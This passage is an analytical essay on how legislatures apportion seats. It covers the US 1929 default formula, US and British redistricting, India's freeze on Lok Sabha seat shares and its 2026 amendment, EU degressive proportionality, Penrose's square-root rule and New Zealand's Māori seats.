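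Congressmen complained instead that they couldn't follow Huntington's method. W. S. Rossiter, a census adviser who had once recommended it, came to doubt that the average legislator would understand it even if "explained 24 hours continuously". Willcox's method was easier to follow because it came with a table that showed the fractions being rounded up. The two methods differed very little in the seats they assigned, but some members who wanted a larger House used the dispute as a pretext for delay. Vandenberg avoided the dispute by leaving the choice of formula out of the bill and making the most recently used method the default.

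Major fractions and equal proportions gave identical results after the 1930 census but differed by one seat after the 1940 census. That seat would be either the seventh for Arkansas, which had 1,949,387 people, or the eighteenth for Michigan, which had 5,256,106. Equal proportions gave Arkansas the higher priority value, 300,797 to 300,472, while major fractions put Michigan ahead, 300,349 to 299,906. Arkansas was solidly Democratic and Michigan leaned Republican. A Democratic Congress chose equal proportions and made it the permanent method by law.

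The default did not keep politics out entirely, because Congress could still replace it with a new act. But the argument in 1941 was about one seat, and the rest of the apportionment was safe. The choice of formula still makes only a small difference. In *The entire U.S. is built on algorithmic governance*, Bouk told the journalist Scola that major fractions would have given Ohio and New York the seats that went to Montana and Rhode Island after the 2020 census.

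### A House size nobody revisits

The Act left Congress free to choose a new House size every ten years, but Congress has never done so. Bouk describes the default as a backstop that became the only method in use. The average member represented about 211,000 people in 1911 and about 761,000 after the 2020 census.

A larger House would do little to equalise representation among the states, except by reducing rounding errors, which are large for the smallest states. Since the 2020 census, Delaware has had one member for about 990,000 people, and Montana has had two for about 1,085,000. A larger House would also prevent some states from losing seats. Eleven of the thirteen states that lost seats after the 1990 census had gained population. By Bouk's figures, nineteen extra seats in 2021 would have let all seven losing states keep the seats they had.

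Kromkowski and Kromkowski object on more democratic grounds. Congress has not explicitly approved any apportionment since 1929, and states that lose seats have had no bill to amend and nobody to bargain with. This is a real loss, but in the 1920s those opportunities to bargain allowed Congress to leave the seats unchanged. Bouk wants Congress either to enlarge the House by law and keep the automatic formula, or to make the whole decision itself every ten years. The first option looks much safer. Bouk himself has "zero confidence" that Congress can apportion seats when one state's gain must be another's loss, and a future majority could always impose a cap again. An automatic formula could also set the size of the House. One proposal is the cube root of the population, which would now give about 690 seats.

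### The districts inside the states

The second drawback was the loss of the requirement that House districts have roughly equal populations. Since 1872 Congress had told the states to make district populations as nearly equal as practicable. It had provided no way to enforce this, but the average deviation in district populations still fell from more than 10 percent in 1842 to about 7 percent between 1872 and 1900. In January 1929 Fenn moved to strike the requirement from the bill, and the House agreed with almost no debate.

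Historians disagree about the reason. Karlan reports two views. One is that members were concentrating on apportionment and thought districting unimportant. The other is that Fenn made a private deal so that rural members could keep their seats even as their districts lost population. Napolio and Jenkins favour a similar explanation, that members accepted the new count because friendly state legislatures would be free to protect them. Their evidence is mixed. On the final vote, Republicans from states with Republican legislatures were 23 points more likely to support the bill than Republicans from states with Democratic ones. But the gap was 47 points for Republicans from states with divided legislatures, which should have been less useful to them than friendly ones. They found no clear effect for Democrats.

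States soon used their freedom to draw unequal districts. Mississippi lost a seat after 1930 and merged two districts, which left one district with about 400,000 people and another with fewer than 200,000. A voter sued, but in *Wood v. Broom* (1932) the Supreme Court ruled that the equal-population requirement had expired with the old apportionment law. Mississippi had argued that its districts were roughly equal in qualified voters, whom its brief described as "native whites". The more populous district was in the Delta, where most residents were Black and the state did not let them vote. Average population deviations among House districts rose above 20 percent.

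Illinois shows how little a court could do without a default to fall back on. The state's highest court struck down a 1931 map whose districts ranged from 158,738 to 541,785 people. The legislature did not replace it, so the state returned to its 1901 map, which was even more unequal. When voters challenged the 1901 map in *Colegrove v. Green* (1946), the Supreme Court rejected their challenge, and Justice Felix Frankfurter urged it to stay out of the "political thicket".

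The Court changed course in the 1960s. In *Wesberry v. Sanders* (1964), voters from Atlanta complained that their House district had 823,680 people while another in Georgia had 272,154. The Court held that the Constitution requires a state's House districts to be as equal in population as practicable. Justice Hugo Black, who as a senator in 1929 had denied that the Constitution required reapportionment every ten years, wrote the opinion. Four months later, in *Reynolds v. Sims*, the Court extended the principle to state legislatures. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that "legislators represent people, not trees or acres". The case came from Alabama, where some senate districts had about 41 times as many people as others.

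Karlan stresses that these cases were also about race, because underpopulated rural districts had kept segregationists in power across the South. Warren used to say that if *Reynolds* had come before 1954, the Court would not have needed to decide *Brown v. Board of Education*, its ruling against segregated schools.

The rulings also made the census a trigger for redistricting. Legislatures now redraw their districts every ten years because a state that keeps its old map after a census can expect to lose in court. The Court has been strict about House districts. In 1983 it rejected a New Jersey map in which the populations of the largest and smallest districts differed by less than 0.7 percent of the average. No such strict standard applies between states, as Delaware and Montana show.

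### Britain's boundary reviews

Britain adopted an automatic trigger much later, after similar trouble. Permanent boundary commissions, now one for each of its four nations, have reviewed the seats at intervals since 1944. Until 2020, their recommendations took effect only if ministers put them to Parliament and both houses approved.

In 1969 the Labour government expected to lose seats under the new boundaries. The law required the home secretary, James Callaghan, to present the commissions' proposals, so he presented them and had Labour members vote them down. The 1970 election used constituency boundaries from the 1950s.

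The next long stall began with a 2011 act that required a cut from 650 seats to 600 and stricter equality between constituencies. After the Conservatives abandoned a plan to reform the House of Lords, their coalition partners, the Liberal Democrats, joined Labour in January 2013 in postponing the boundary review. The boundary commissions started again and finished in September 2018, but by then the government had no majority of its own, and it never put their proposals to a vote. The 2019 election in England still used constituencies based on the electoral register of 2000.

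The Parliamentary Constituencies Act 2020 removed Parliament's vote on the commissions' final recommendations. Ministers must now put them into effect and may not alter them unless a commission asks for a change. The Act also restored the total to 650 seats. This surely made it easier to pass, since members no longer faced the loss of fifty seats, much as enlarging the House had once made reapportionment easier for Congress to pass.

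The first review under the new rules gave England ten more seats and took two from Scotland and eight of Wales's forty. Members of Parliament had no vote on these changes, and the new constituencies were in use by the election of July 2024.

Britain's trigger covers more than the American one, because the same review allocates seats among the nations and draws the constituencies. However, the commissions count only registered voters rather than all residents. Parliament could repeal the 2020 Act by an ordinary vote, as Congress could repeal its own default, but members who wanted to keep seats lost in a count would have to win a public vote to do so.

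## What an indexed rule rewards: India's freeze on seat shares

India dropped indexed shares in 1976 by amending its constitution. Until then, seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, had followed population under Articles 81 and 82. Indians call this adjustment delimitation, which covers both apportioning seats among the states and drawing constituencies within them. Over the three rounds before the freeze, the House grew from 494 members to 522 and then 543, according to *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different* (Patel, 2026).

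### A freeze in the name of family planning

India froze each state's share of seats because the national government wanted fewer births. In 1976 Karan Singh, the minister for health and family planning, described a complaint from some states. The government was urging them to limit their populations, but "states which do well in this field face reduction of representation in Parliament", while states that did badly gained seats. The remedy in Singh's *Population Policy Statement* was to base representation on the 1971 census until 2001 and ignore the counts of 1981 and 1991. The 42nd Amendment wrote this into the constitution the same year, during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended democracy.

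Singh's policy would also have made part of the national government's aid to each state depend on the state's results in family planning. The Janata government, which took office after the 1977 election, discarded the policy's main provisions and repealed much of the 42nd Amendment, but kept the freeze.

The freeze was due to end with the first census after 2000. That census had already begun by the time the government acted, according to the official reasons attached to *The Constitution (Eighty Fourth Amendment) Act, 2002* (2002). The government therefore extended the freeze to the first census after 2026. Their next paragraph, reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 2 in The Constitution (Eighty-Fourth Amendment) Act, 2002* (2002), describes the extension as "a motivational measure" to help state governments stabilise their populations. Parliament passed the amendment in 2001, half the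 states ratified it, and the president signed it in February 2002.

The extension still allowed a commission to redraw constituencies within each state, first using the 1991 census and later the 2001 census. The commission finished in 2008. Voters in different constituencies in Bihar could therefore expect their votes to carry similar weight, but the gap in weight between a vote in Bihar and one in Kerala kept widening.

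### Whether seats affect birth rates

An indexed rule rewards growth in the arithmetical sense. A state's new number of seats is roughly its old number multiplied by its own growth factor and divided by the country's, so a state gains seats only if it grows faster than the country as a whole. Kerala, on the south-western coast, has 70 percent more people than in 1971 but would lose six of its twenty seats if seats were reallocated by current population, because India's population has more than doubled.

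This doesn't mean that anyone has children, or discourages others from having them, because of seats. Each Lok Sabha member represents about 2.7 million people on average, so one more child would add about one 2.7-millionth of a seat to the state's share and bring the parents nothing extra. A state government has more influence over births than any family does, but it would wait a long time for more seats. The children would first have to be counted in a census, which might be ten years away, and then a commission would have to finish its work, which took the last one six years. The state would be paying for the children's vaccinations and schools in the meantime.

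Singh's account suggests that the penalty was weak. The states that complained of losing seats were succeeding in family planning, and had done so while seats still followed population. To show that the incentive worked as Singh feared, someone would need to find a state that had slowed its programme to protect its seats, and his passage on the subject contains no example. The reasons given for extending the freeze mention the progress of family planning in different parts of the country, but do not attribute any of it to the freeze.

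Population growth after the freeze points the same way. From 1976 no state could gain a seat by growing, yet populations in the north continued to grow much faster than those in the south, so the prospect of more seats in the Lok Sabha wasn't what kept northern birth rates high. This doesn't prove that the freeze had no effect, because it covered every state at once and left none under the old rule for comparison. A few southern governments might have become less enthusiastic about family planning if they had lost seats after each census.

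"Motivational measure" overstates what the freeze did. The freeze gave a state no seats for lowering its birth rate. It removed both the penalty for doing so and the bonus for growing, so a state government that thought only about its number of seats would have become indifferent to births. The gain from slow growth went to individual voters, whose share of a fixed number of seats rose relative to that of voters elsewhere.

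That leaves an argument from fairness. The national government asked the states to lower their birth rates, and some did. An indexed rule would then have reduced their influence in Parliament as a direct result. One can think this unfair even if the incentive had no effect on any state's birth rate.

The incentive is weak here because human populations respond slowly and no one controls them. It would be much stronger for a group that could add members quickly by copying.

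### Fifty years of drift

According to Tillin and colleagues, the population of Bihar, a poor northern state, has grown by about 215 percent since 1971, while Kerala's has grown by 70 percent. If votes in the two states had equal weight in 1971, a vote in Kerala now has about 1.85 times the weight of a vote in Bihar (3.15 ÷ 1.70).

As a check, the 2011 census counted 104.1 million people in Bihar, which had 40 seats, or 2.6 million people per member. Kerala had 33.4 million people and 20 seats, or 1.67 million per member. The ratio of 1.56 fits a gap that has widened by about 1.1 percent a year since 1971, too slowly to cause alarm in any single parliament.

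By the Samuels–Snyder index, about 8 percent of the House's seats, or roughly 44 of 543, are misallocated. That is somewhat above the 6 percent average for lower houses but well below the worst cases. Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state, and Bihar each have a share of seats about two percentage points below their share of the population. Tamil Nadu's share of seats is about two points above its share of the population, and Kerala's is about one point above. The mismatch is also unusually spread out, whereas Buenos Aires alone accounts for nearly 40 percent of Argentina's.

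Tillin and colleagues also calculated how a recount would reallocate seats if the House stayed at 543. The recount would apply only to the twenty states with more than six million people, since smaller states and the territories have their own allocations. This is one reason fewer than 44 seats would move.

| State | Seats now | With the 2011 census | With 2026 projections | Change from now to 2026 |
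|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 88 | 91 | +11 |
| Bihar | 40 | 46 | 49 | +9 |
| Rajasthan | 25 | 30 | 31 | +6 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 29 | 32 | 33 | +4 |
| Karnataka | 28 | 27 | 26 | −2 |
| West Bengal | 42 | 40 | 38 | −4 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 25 | 22 | 20 | −5 |
| Kerala | 20 | 15 | 14 | −6 |
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 32 | 29 | −10 |

The longer the freeze lasts, the more seats some states would have to give up to end it. In 2001, when Parliament was extending the freeze, the political scientist Alistair McMillan put the number at 19. It rises to 26 on the 2011 census and 36 on the 2026 projections.

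The five southern states would lose a fifth of their seats, falling from 129 to 103. West Bengal and Odisha in the east and Punjab in the north would also lose seats, while Maharashtra, the rich western state that contains Mumbai, would keep the same number.

### Equal votes against protected states

The northern case is simpler. A vote in Bihar carries just over half the weight of a vote in Kerala, although Article 81 promised them equal weight. Most Indians now alive were born after the freeze began, so they had no part in the policy it was meant to support. A young woman in Patna, Bihar's capital, has less say in national politics because of how many children her grandparents' generation had, and deciding to have none herself would not restore any of her vote's weight.

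Southern leaders answer that the north is asking them to give up seats as well as money. The southern states produce a disproportionate share of India's economic output, and through the national budget they finance transfers to poorer and more populous states in the north. Tillin and colleagues describe an informal balance in which the south has had extra representation and the north has received extra money. Full indexing would end the south's extra representation and leave the transfers in place. Partly for this reason, the chief minister of Tamil Nadu called the plan put forward in April 2026 a "massive historic injustice".

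Fiscal contribution is a poor principle for sharing out seats. Locke wanted places represented according to what they contribute to the public, but no modern democracy gives a rich citizen more votes than a poor one, and it is hard to see why rich states should be treated differently. The freeze also doesn't consistently favor richer states. Gujarat and Haryana, which are richer than average, would each gain two seats from a recount, and Odisha, which is poorer, would lose three. If southern taxpayers are paying too much, the natural fix is to change the formula for transfers.

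The argument that states deserve protection because they complied with national policy is stronger. The government asked states to curb births, and in 1976 it promised that those that succeeded would not lose seats. But that promise was set to end in 2001, and states that relied on it kept the benefit for a quarter of a century after that. Honouring it forever would make each new generation of Biharis accept less representation to compensate Kerala for a policy that voters in both states have mostly forgotten.

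The south's need for security seems to me the hardest concern to answer. In most federations, an upper house protects the smaller members by giving them more seats than their populations would justify. India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha, allocates seats largely by population, and Tillin and colleagues find it the least malapportioned upper house of any federal democracy. The south therefore gets most of its protection from its surplus of seats in the Lok Sabha.

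Even with the surplus, the south can't block a constitutional amendment alone. If all 543 members vote, blocking one takes 182, so a united south would need 53 allies today and 79 after a recount. Southern members belong to rival parties and rarely vote together. Still, the difference could matter on questions such as language or taxation, where the south might be permanently outvoted.

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which leads the national government, is strong in the underrepresented states and has struggled in Tamil Nadu and Kerala, so reallocating seats by current population would probably help it and its allies. Opponents can reasonably distrust a call for equal votes from a party that expects to benefit, but its motives don't affect whether Biharis deserve equal votes.

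### The April bill and the December bill

The freeze was due to lapse after the next census, which takes 1 March 2027 as its reference date. If Parliament did nothing, seats would follow population again. The government did not want to wait, because its 2023 amendment reserving a third of the seats for women takes effect only after a new census and delimitation, and these were unlikely to be finished before the 2029 election.

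In April 2026 the government called a special session and introduced three bills to raise the maximum size of the Lok Sabha from 550 members to 850 and allow the next delimitation to use the latest published census, from 2011. Ministers insisted that every state would keep its share of the seats, but the main bill returned to allocating seats in proportion to population, as Surya and Sriram (2026) noted in *Issues for Consideration*, a briefing from an Indian institute that studies legislation. They calculated that in a House 50 percent larger, Tamil Nadu would rise from 39 seats to 48, but its share would fall from 7.2 to 5.9 percent.

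They also objected that the bill let Parliament decide by ordinary law when to hold a delimitation and which census to use. Any government with a simple majority could have picked the year and census that suited it.

Late in the debate the home minister, Amit Shah, offered to "return in an hour with an amendment" guaranteeing the shares. The opposition didn't take up the offer. The bill received 298 votes to 230, short of the 352 it needed with 528 members voting.

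The government returned on 30 November with the 132nd Amendment Bill, which writes the guarantee into the text. It increases every state's seats by half, sets the same maximum of 850, and freezes each state's share of seats until 2051. Commissions will redraw constituencies within states using the latest published census, which will again be the 2011 census unless the new figures are published first.

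This version passed the Lok Sabha on 1 December by 363 to 166, ten votes more than the two-thirds it needed (LiveLaw, *Delimitation*, 2026). The Rajya Sabha approved it two days later by 177 to 65 (Bakshi, *Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill On Delimitation Crosses Rajya Sabha By 177-65*, 2026). The number of members voting in the Lok Sabha had changed by only one since April, but 65 more voted yes.

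If the government had waited for the census, it could have had full indexing without passing any legislation, and its own party would probably have gained. Instead, it chose a bill that could pass soon and accepted another 25 years of fixed shares.

### Half as many seats again

An increase of one half makes the new seats a third of the enlarged House, which is exactly the proportion reserved for women. As Tillin and colleagues understood the April plan, all the new seats were to go to women, so no sitting man would have had to give up his place.

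Under the same increase, no state loses seats, but the ratio of vote weights does not change, as with any proportional enlargement. Kerala goes from 20 seats to 30 and Bihar from 40 to 60, and a Keralan's vote is still worth 1.85 times a Bihari's. The number of misplaced seats rises from 44 to 66, because the misplaced share stays at 8 percent while the total grows to about 815. Hindustan Times' *A bigger Lok Sabha, a wider imbalance* (2026) concludes that static shares and diverging populations have moved India further from "one person, one vote, one value".

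The enlargement doesn't harm the south either. Uttar Pradesh's lead over Tamil Nadu would grow from 41 seats to 61, but a majority would also require 50% more votes, so the extra members would bring Uttar Pradesh no closer to one.

A larger House can remove the imbalance if the new seats are distributed according to population. Tillin and colleagues compared the two ways of filling an enlarged House. Their total is 824 seats because they multiplied existing seat counts by one and a half and rounded up the many half-seats.

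| State | Seats now | 824 seats, shares fixed | 824 seats, by 2026 population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 120 | 139 |
| Bihar | 40 | 60 | 76 |
| Rajasthan | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 25 | 38 | 31 |
| Kerala | 20 | 30 | 21 |
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 59 | 44 |

None of the twenty large states has fewer seats than today in either version. Tamil Nadu gains five even when seats follow population, but it would have fifteen more under fixed shares. Its objection to indexing therefore rests on those fifteen seats.

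India needs fewer than 824 seats to keep every state from losing any. The US Congress enlarged its House for decades to avoid such losses, and India followed the same principle after the 1971 census. Tillin and colleagues used the method of major fractions to find the smallest House that would prevent losses now. The minimum depends on Kerala, which has 20 seats. To keep them, its population divided by the number of people per seat must be at least 19.5, which the method rounds up to 20. The researchers' figures imply that Kerala has about 36.2 million people, so there can be at most 1.86 million people per seat, which requires a House of about 775.

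That number is sensitive to the population projection. In 2019, Vaishnav and a co-author made the same calculation with a projection that had about four million fewer people in Kerala, and they got 848. Whichever number is right, India could have fully indexed seats to population without any large state losing a seat, and probably in a smaller House than the one Parliament has just approved. But Kerala's share of seats would have fallen from 3.7 to 2.6 percent, and the southern states were trying to prevent that.

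Enlarging the House also brings the average constituency down from 2.7 million people to about 1.8 million, still more than twice the size of an American one. Surya and Sriram warned in April that each member would have less time to speak and less chance of asking a question. They also pointed out that the Rajya Sabha, which the April bill left at its existing size, would count for less when the two houses sit together to settle a disagreement. That is a disadvantage for states that worry about being outvoted in the lower house, even though their shares are safe.

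### Ratification and the courts

After Parliament passed the December bill, at least 14 of the 28 state legislatures still had to ratify it before the president could assent, because it changes the representation of states (IANS, *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026*, 2026). The constitution sets no deadline for this. By 8 December, five states had ratified the bill and at least 13 more expected to consider it that week (Hindustan Times, *Delimitation bill ratified by 5 states; more to follow*, 2026). If nine of those agree, the bill will have enough.

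States' positions on the bill have not matched how many seats they would lose in a recount. Andhra Pradesh, which would lose five, ratified the bill unanimously on 7 December (Hindustan Times' *Andhra Pradesh unanimously ratifies Constitution amendment bill* (2026)). Its chief minister is an ally of the national government. Neighbouring Karnataka would lose two in a recount, and the bill would raise its total from 28 seats to 42. But the opposition Congress party governs the state, and its leader there promised to fight the bill "tooth and nail" (Hindustan Times' *Karnataka rules out ratifying delimitation bill, will oppose it ‘tooth and nail’* (2026)).

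Tamil Nadu's parties had already split over delimitation in August, when the chief minister, C. Joseph Vijay, moved a resolution against it. The leader of the rival AIADMK opposed the resolution. He argued that the state should not suffer for having controlled its population, but that it could go from 39 members to 59 if delimitation protected its share (IANS's *AIADMK, BJP oppose CM Vijay's delimitation resolution* (2026)).

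Some of the resistance is about constituency boundaries. The bill protects each state's number of seats, but a commission will still redraw every constituency, and Bar & Bench's *Constitution (132nd Amendment) Bill* (2026) reports fears that the ruling party will manipulate the boundaries. Courts can offer only limited help because the constitution generally shields a delimitation commission's orders from judicial review, according to LiveLaw's *Can Delimitation Commission's Decisions Be Challenged In Courts?* (2026).

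A challenge to the freeze itself looks difficult too. In July 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a petition against using the 1971 census, letting the petitioner withdraw and suggesting that the matter be taken to the authorities (Jain, *Supreme Court Refuses To Entertain Plea Challenging Freeze*, 2026). On the day of the Lok Sabha vote, the Congress politician Manish Tewari argued that the new bill conflicts with Article 81 (The New Indian Express, *Manish Tewari challenges validity of 132nd amendment bill*, 2026), but Parliament can amend that article. A challenger would have to persuade the Court that equal representation of the states' populations is part of the constitution's "basic structure", which the Court has held that no amendment may destroy, even though India has gone without equal representation for fifty years.

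### Temporary for the third time

The first freeze was to last until 2001, the second until the first census after 2026, and the third will last until 2051 if the states ratify it. Both times an end date approached, Parliament postponed it by about 25 years.

The expiry dates made indexing the default, much as the American act of 1929 did, so defenders of fixed shares needed two-thirds of both houses and half the states to stop it. The default was enough in America because the states that stood to lose could not find a majority, but in India they twice found far more than a majority. A default can overcome delay and obstruction, but not a broad coalition that prefers the old shares or will accept them to get something else. The December bill offered members from the north 50% more seats in their own states immediately. Full indexing would have given their voters more, but later and after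 a bitter fight.

Waiting also makes the next decision harder. If Bihar and Kerala keep diverging at the pace of the past half-century, the ratio of their vote weights will be about 2.45 in 2051. Bihar's birth rate may fall faster than this projection assumes, but even if both populations grew at the same rate from now on, the ratio would stay at 1.85. In 2051, Tamil Nadu and Kerala would probably have to give up more seats than they would now, and they will have held those seats for 50 years longer than the first freeze was meant to last.

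## Rules between freezing and full indexing

India's Parliament has argued for fifty years over whether each state should keep its share of seats or have it follow population. Other legislatures have adopted rules between these two. Some let seats rise with population, but more slowly. Others freeze one part of the system and let the rest change. India's freeze had end dates, and it would also count as a compromise if Parliament had kept to them.

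### A base for every state and the rest by population

The European Union's treaties give every member state at least 6 seats in the European Parliament and no state more than 96. Within those limits, the allocation must follow degressive proportionality. Under the Parliament's 2007 definition, quoted in *Degressive proportionality in the European Parliament* (2011), a larger state may never have fewer seats than a smaller one, and each of its members must represent more people than each member from the smaller state.

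Many different allocations satisfy both conditions, so governments have usually bargained over the numbers. In February 2011 a group of mathematicians led by Geoffrey Grimmett offered the Parliament's constitutional committee a formula instead, which they called the Cambridge Compromise. Every state receives five base seats, and the remaining seats follow population:

seats = 5 + (population ÷ d, rounded up), to a maximum of 96.

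Here d is the number of people needed for each seat beyond the base, and officials adjust it until the seats add up to the size of the chamber. Rounding up guarantees even the smallest state a sixth seat. For a Parliament of 700 members and 27 states, *A 700-seat no-loss composition for the 2019 European Parliament* (2017) set d at 890,000. The base took up 135 seats, and the other 565 were allocated by population. The table applies the formula to states of various sizes but omits the proposal's guarantee that no state would lose seats.

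| Population | Seats | People per seat |
|---|---|---|
| 450,000 | 6 | 75,000 |
| 5 million | 11 | 455,000 |
| 10 million | 17 | 588,000 |
| 40 million | 50 | 800,000 |
| 82 million | 96 (98 without the cap) | 854,000 |

Before rounding and the cap, a state of p people has

p ÷ (5 + p ÷ d) = 1 ÷ (5 ÷ p + 1 ÷ d)

people per seat. As p grows, 5 ÷ p shrinks, so the number of people per seat rises towards d without ever reaching it. The formula is therefore always degressive before rounding. Rounding can spoil this at the edges. A state of 890,000 people gets 6 seats, or one for every 148,000 people, but a single extra resident would bring it a seventh seat and lower the figure to 127,000. This is why *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise* (2011) also asked the Parliament to revise its definition, so that the test would apply to the unrounded numbers.

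This allocation makes votes very unequal. A vote in the smallest state in the table has eleven times the weight of a vote in the largest. Germany, with about 82 million of the 445 million people in those 27 states, would get about 129 of the 700 seats by population alone. Under the cap it gets 96, and it would get no more if its population grew.

Larger states accept this partly because the national governments must agree unanimously on how to divide the seats, so Malta's consent matters as much as Germany's. Strict proportionality would also have entitled Malta to less than one member, and even one could hardly speak for both its government's supporters and its opposition. Larger states also have power in the Council, where governments vote on most EU laws under rules that take population into account. In effect, each state gets its base seats for being a party to a treaty and the rest for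 its people.

Even so, only one speaker besides the member in charge of the report supported the formula when the committee debated it. *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018) explains why. Compared with 2014, the largest and smallest thirds of states would have kept or gained seats, while the middle third would have kept or lost them. The prospect of losing seats had also led eleven American states to block reapportionment in the 1920s. Britain's departure in 2020 postponed the conflict by freeing 73 seats, some of which governments could give to underrepresented states without taking any from the others.

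A state could exploit the formula by dividing, because each part would receive its own base. Czechia and Slovakia, with about 10.5 and 5.4 million people, would get 17 and 12 seats, for a total of 29, whereas a single Czechoslovakia would get 23. They separated eleven years before they joined the Union, so they did not do it to gain seats. A region that separated today would need every existing member to agree to admit it as a new state.

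### Penrose's square root

In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed a different way of favouring small states. He asked how much each country's vote should weigh in an assembly where each country has one delegate, who casts a single indivisible vote.

Penrose measured a person's voting power as the probability that their vote changes the outcome when everybody else votes at random, as *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) sets out. Within a country of N voters, one vote is decisive only if all the others tie. If each of them in effect tosses a coin, the chance of a tie is roughly

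√(2 ÷ πN).

One voter's chance of deciding the delegate's vote is about one in 1,250 among a million voters, and about one in 2,500 among four million. Quadrupling the number of voters therefore halves each one's influence on the delegate, rather than cutting it to a quarter. A citizen's influence on the assembly is this chance multiplied by the chance that the delegate's vote is decisive there. For citizens of every country to have equal influence, the delegate's chance of being decisive must rise in proportion to the square root of the country's number of voters.

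A delegate's power can differ from the weight of the delegate's vote. With a simple majority, a delegate who holds 51 percent of the weight has all the power. Weights that produce exactly the right powers may not exist, so Penrose suggested using the square roots of the populations as weights. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, proposed this for the Council and calculated that a motion should need 62 percent of the total weight to pass, because at that threshold power is nearly proportional to weight. Poland campaigned for the square root in 2007, but the governments chose a double test, under which a law normally needs the support of 55 percent of the states, representing 65 percent of the population.

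This table uses the Uplands and the Coast to show how fast the division of seats changes under each rule, although Penrose did not intend his rule for allocating seats. The base rule gives each region ten seats and divides the other eighty by population.

| | Uplands seats, one generation on | Uplands seats, two generations on | Ratio of vote weights after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 40 | 40 | 4 |
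| Square root | 37 | 29 | 2.4 |
| Base of ten each | 30 | 21 | 1.6 |
| Indexed shares | 25 | 14 | 1 |

Under the square-root rule, the Coast has to grow fourfold relative to the Uplands before the ratio of vote weights doubles, so the Uplands lose their share more gradually than under indexing. But the rule doesn't guarantee them a minimum number of seats, whereas the base rule guarantees them ten, however large the Coast becomes.

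Penrose's reasoning assumes that voters decide independently, but real voters read the same newspapers and belong to the same parties. In the extreme case, where everybody in a country votes alike, *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) notes that one citizen's power falls as 1/N instead of 1/√N. Equal influence would then require weights proportional to population, which is full indexing. The calculation can fail even if voters are independent. If each of a million people has a 51 percent chance of voting yes, a tie is practically impossible.

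The same article nevertheless recommends designing a lasting system for the ideal case of uncorrelated voters. This is a reasonable way to keep today's party loyalties out of a treaty, but the square root then becomes a convention about fairness and can no longer be said to equalise voters' actual influence. Kirsch's *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* studies what weights would be fair when voters influence one another. A rule based on his approach would need an agreed estimate of how closely each country's voters move together, and governments would surely dispute that estimate at least as much as a census.

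Splitting is a more serious weakness. A group of N people has a weight of √N. If it divides into k equal groups, each has a weight of √(N ÷ k), and together they have

k × √(N ÷ k) = √k × √N.

If the Coast's 18 million people reorganised themselves as nine provinces of 2 million, the square-root rule would give them three times their former weight with no new residents. *A power-weighted variant of the EU27 Cambridge Compromise* (2011) considers raising each population to a power E before dividing the seats. With such weights, splitting a group into k equal parts multiplies its total weight by k to the power 1 − E. Splitting therefore gains nothing under full indexing, where E is 1, and multiplies the total by k when E is 0 and every group has the same weight whatever its size.

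The more such a rule favours small groups, the more a large group gains by pretending to be several. Countries rarely divide, because it takes a referendum or a war, but a population that could divide at will would benefit much more from the extra representation given to small groups.

### New Zealand's Māori seats under both rules

New Zealand has used both fixed and indexed representation for Māori, its indigenous people. In 1867 its Parliament created four Māori seats, although their share of the population would have given them about fifteen. Few Māori men could vote at the time, because voting depended on individual property and most Māori land belonged to communities.

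The number of Māori seats stayed at four until the 1996 election, while the Māori share of the population changed. By 1900, after decades of British immigration and Māori deaths from disease, Māori were only about one in eighteen of the population, so four seats in a House of 74 happened to be close to a proportional share. By 1991 they were about one in eight and still had four seats, in a House of 97. Since 1975 they had been able to enrol in general electorates instead, so the four seats were no longer their only representation, but they could not gain a fifth Māori seat however many of them enrolled on the Māori roll.

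The Electoral Act of 1993 tied the number to a count. It fixes the South Island at 16 general seats and uses the average population of those seats as the standard for the whole country:

Māori seats = Māori electoral population ÷ (South Island general electoral population ÷ 16),

rounded to the nearest whole number. The Māori electoral population is everybody of Māori descent, including children, multiplied by the proportion of enrolled Māori who have chosen the Māori roll. Suppose that the South Island's general population is 1,120,000, which makes the standard 70,000. If 900,000 people are of Māori descent and 54 percent of enrolled Māori choose the Māori roll, the electoral population is 486,000, and dividing by 70,000 gives 6.9, or seven seats.

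The number of Māori seats rose to five in 1996, six in 1999 and seven in 2002, where it has stayed. Indexing also transferred control over the number from Parliament to Māori voters, who can raise or lower it by changing rolls. A voter who joins the Māori roll leaves the general roll, so nobody is counted twice. Each Māori seat also represents about as many people as a South Island general seat, so the separate seats reduce equality of representation very little.

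An ordinary majority in Parliament could abolish the Māori seats, while changing the South Island's 16 seats requires three-quarters of Parliament or a referendum. The 2026 election has made abolition a real possibility, because a party found a way to use the Māori seats for more than the Act intended.

New Zealanders cast one vote for a party and another for a local candidate. The party vote normally decides how many of the 120 seats each party holds. But if a party wins more local seats than its party vote entitles it to, it keeps the extra seats, called an overhang, and Parliament grows. In 2026 Te Pāti Māori, which competes for the Māori seats, asked supporters for only their candidate vote and told them to give their party vote to other parties on the left, according to a Radio NZ report quoted in Farrar's *Te Pāti Māori tries to defeat the point of MMP* (2026). Its party vote fell from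 3.1 to 0.6 percent (Farrar, *2026 Final Results by type*, 2026), but it still won five seats, four of them overhang.

MacManus (2026) reported in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* that the governing National Party had six overhang seats of its own, all from general electorates. The right-hand column subtracts both surpluses, on the assumption that nobody would have voted differently.

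| | Seats won | Without any overhang |
|---|---|---|
| National, ACT and New Zealand First | 65 | 59 |
| Labour, Greens and Te Pāti Māori | 58 | 54 |
| Opportunity | 7 | 7 |
| Needed for a majority | 66 | 61 |

Without overhang, the left and the centrist Opportunity party would have had exactly 61 seats, enough to govern, but overhang left them one seat short. Te Pāti Māori's tactic worked as intended, but National's larger overhang more than cancelled its effect. The two overhangs are connected. In *Without the Māori seats, National would probably not have an overhang* (2026), Farrar, a right-leaning blogger, estimated from provisional results that National would have lost about nine general seats if voters on the Māori roll had been on the general roll instead.

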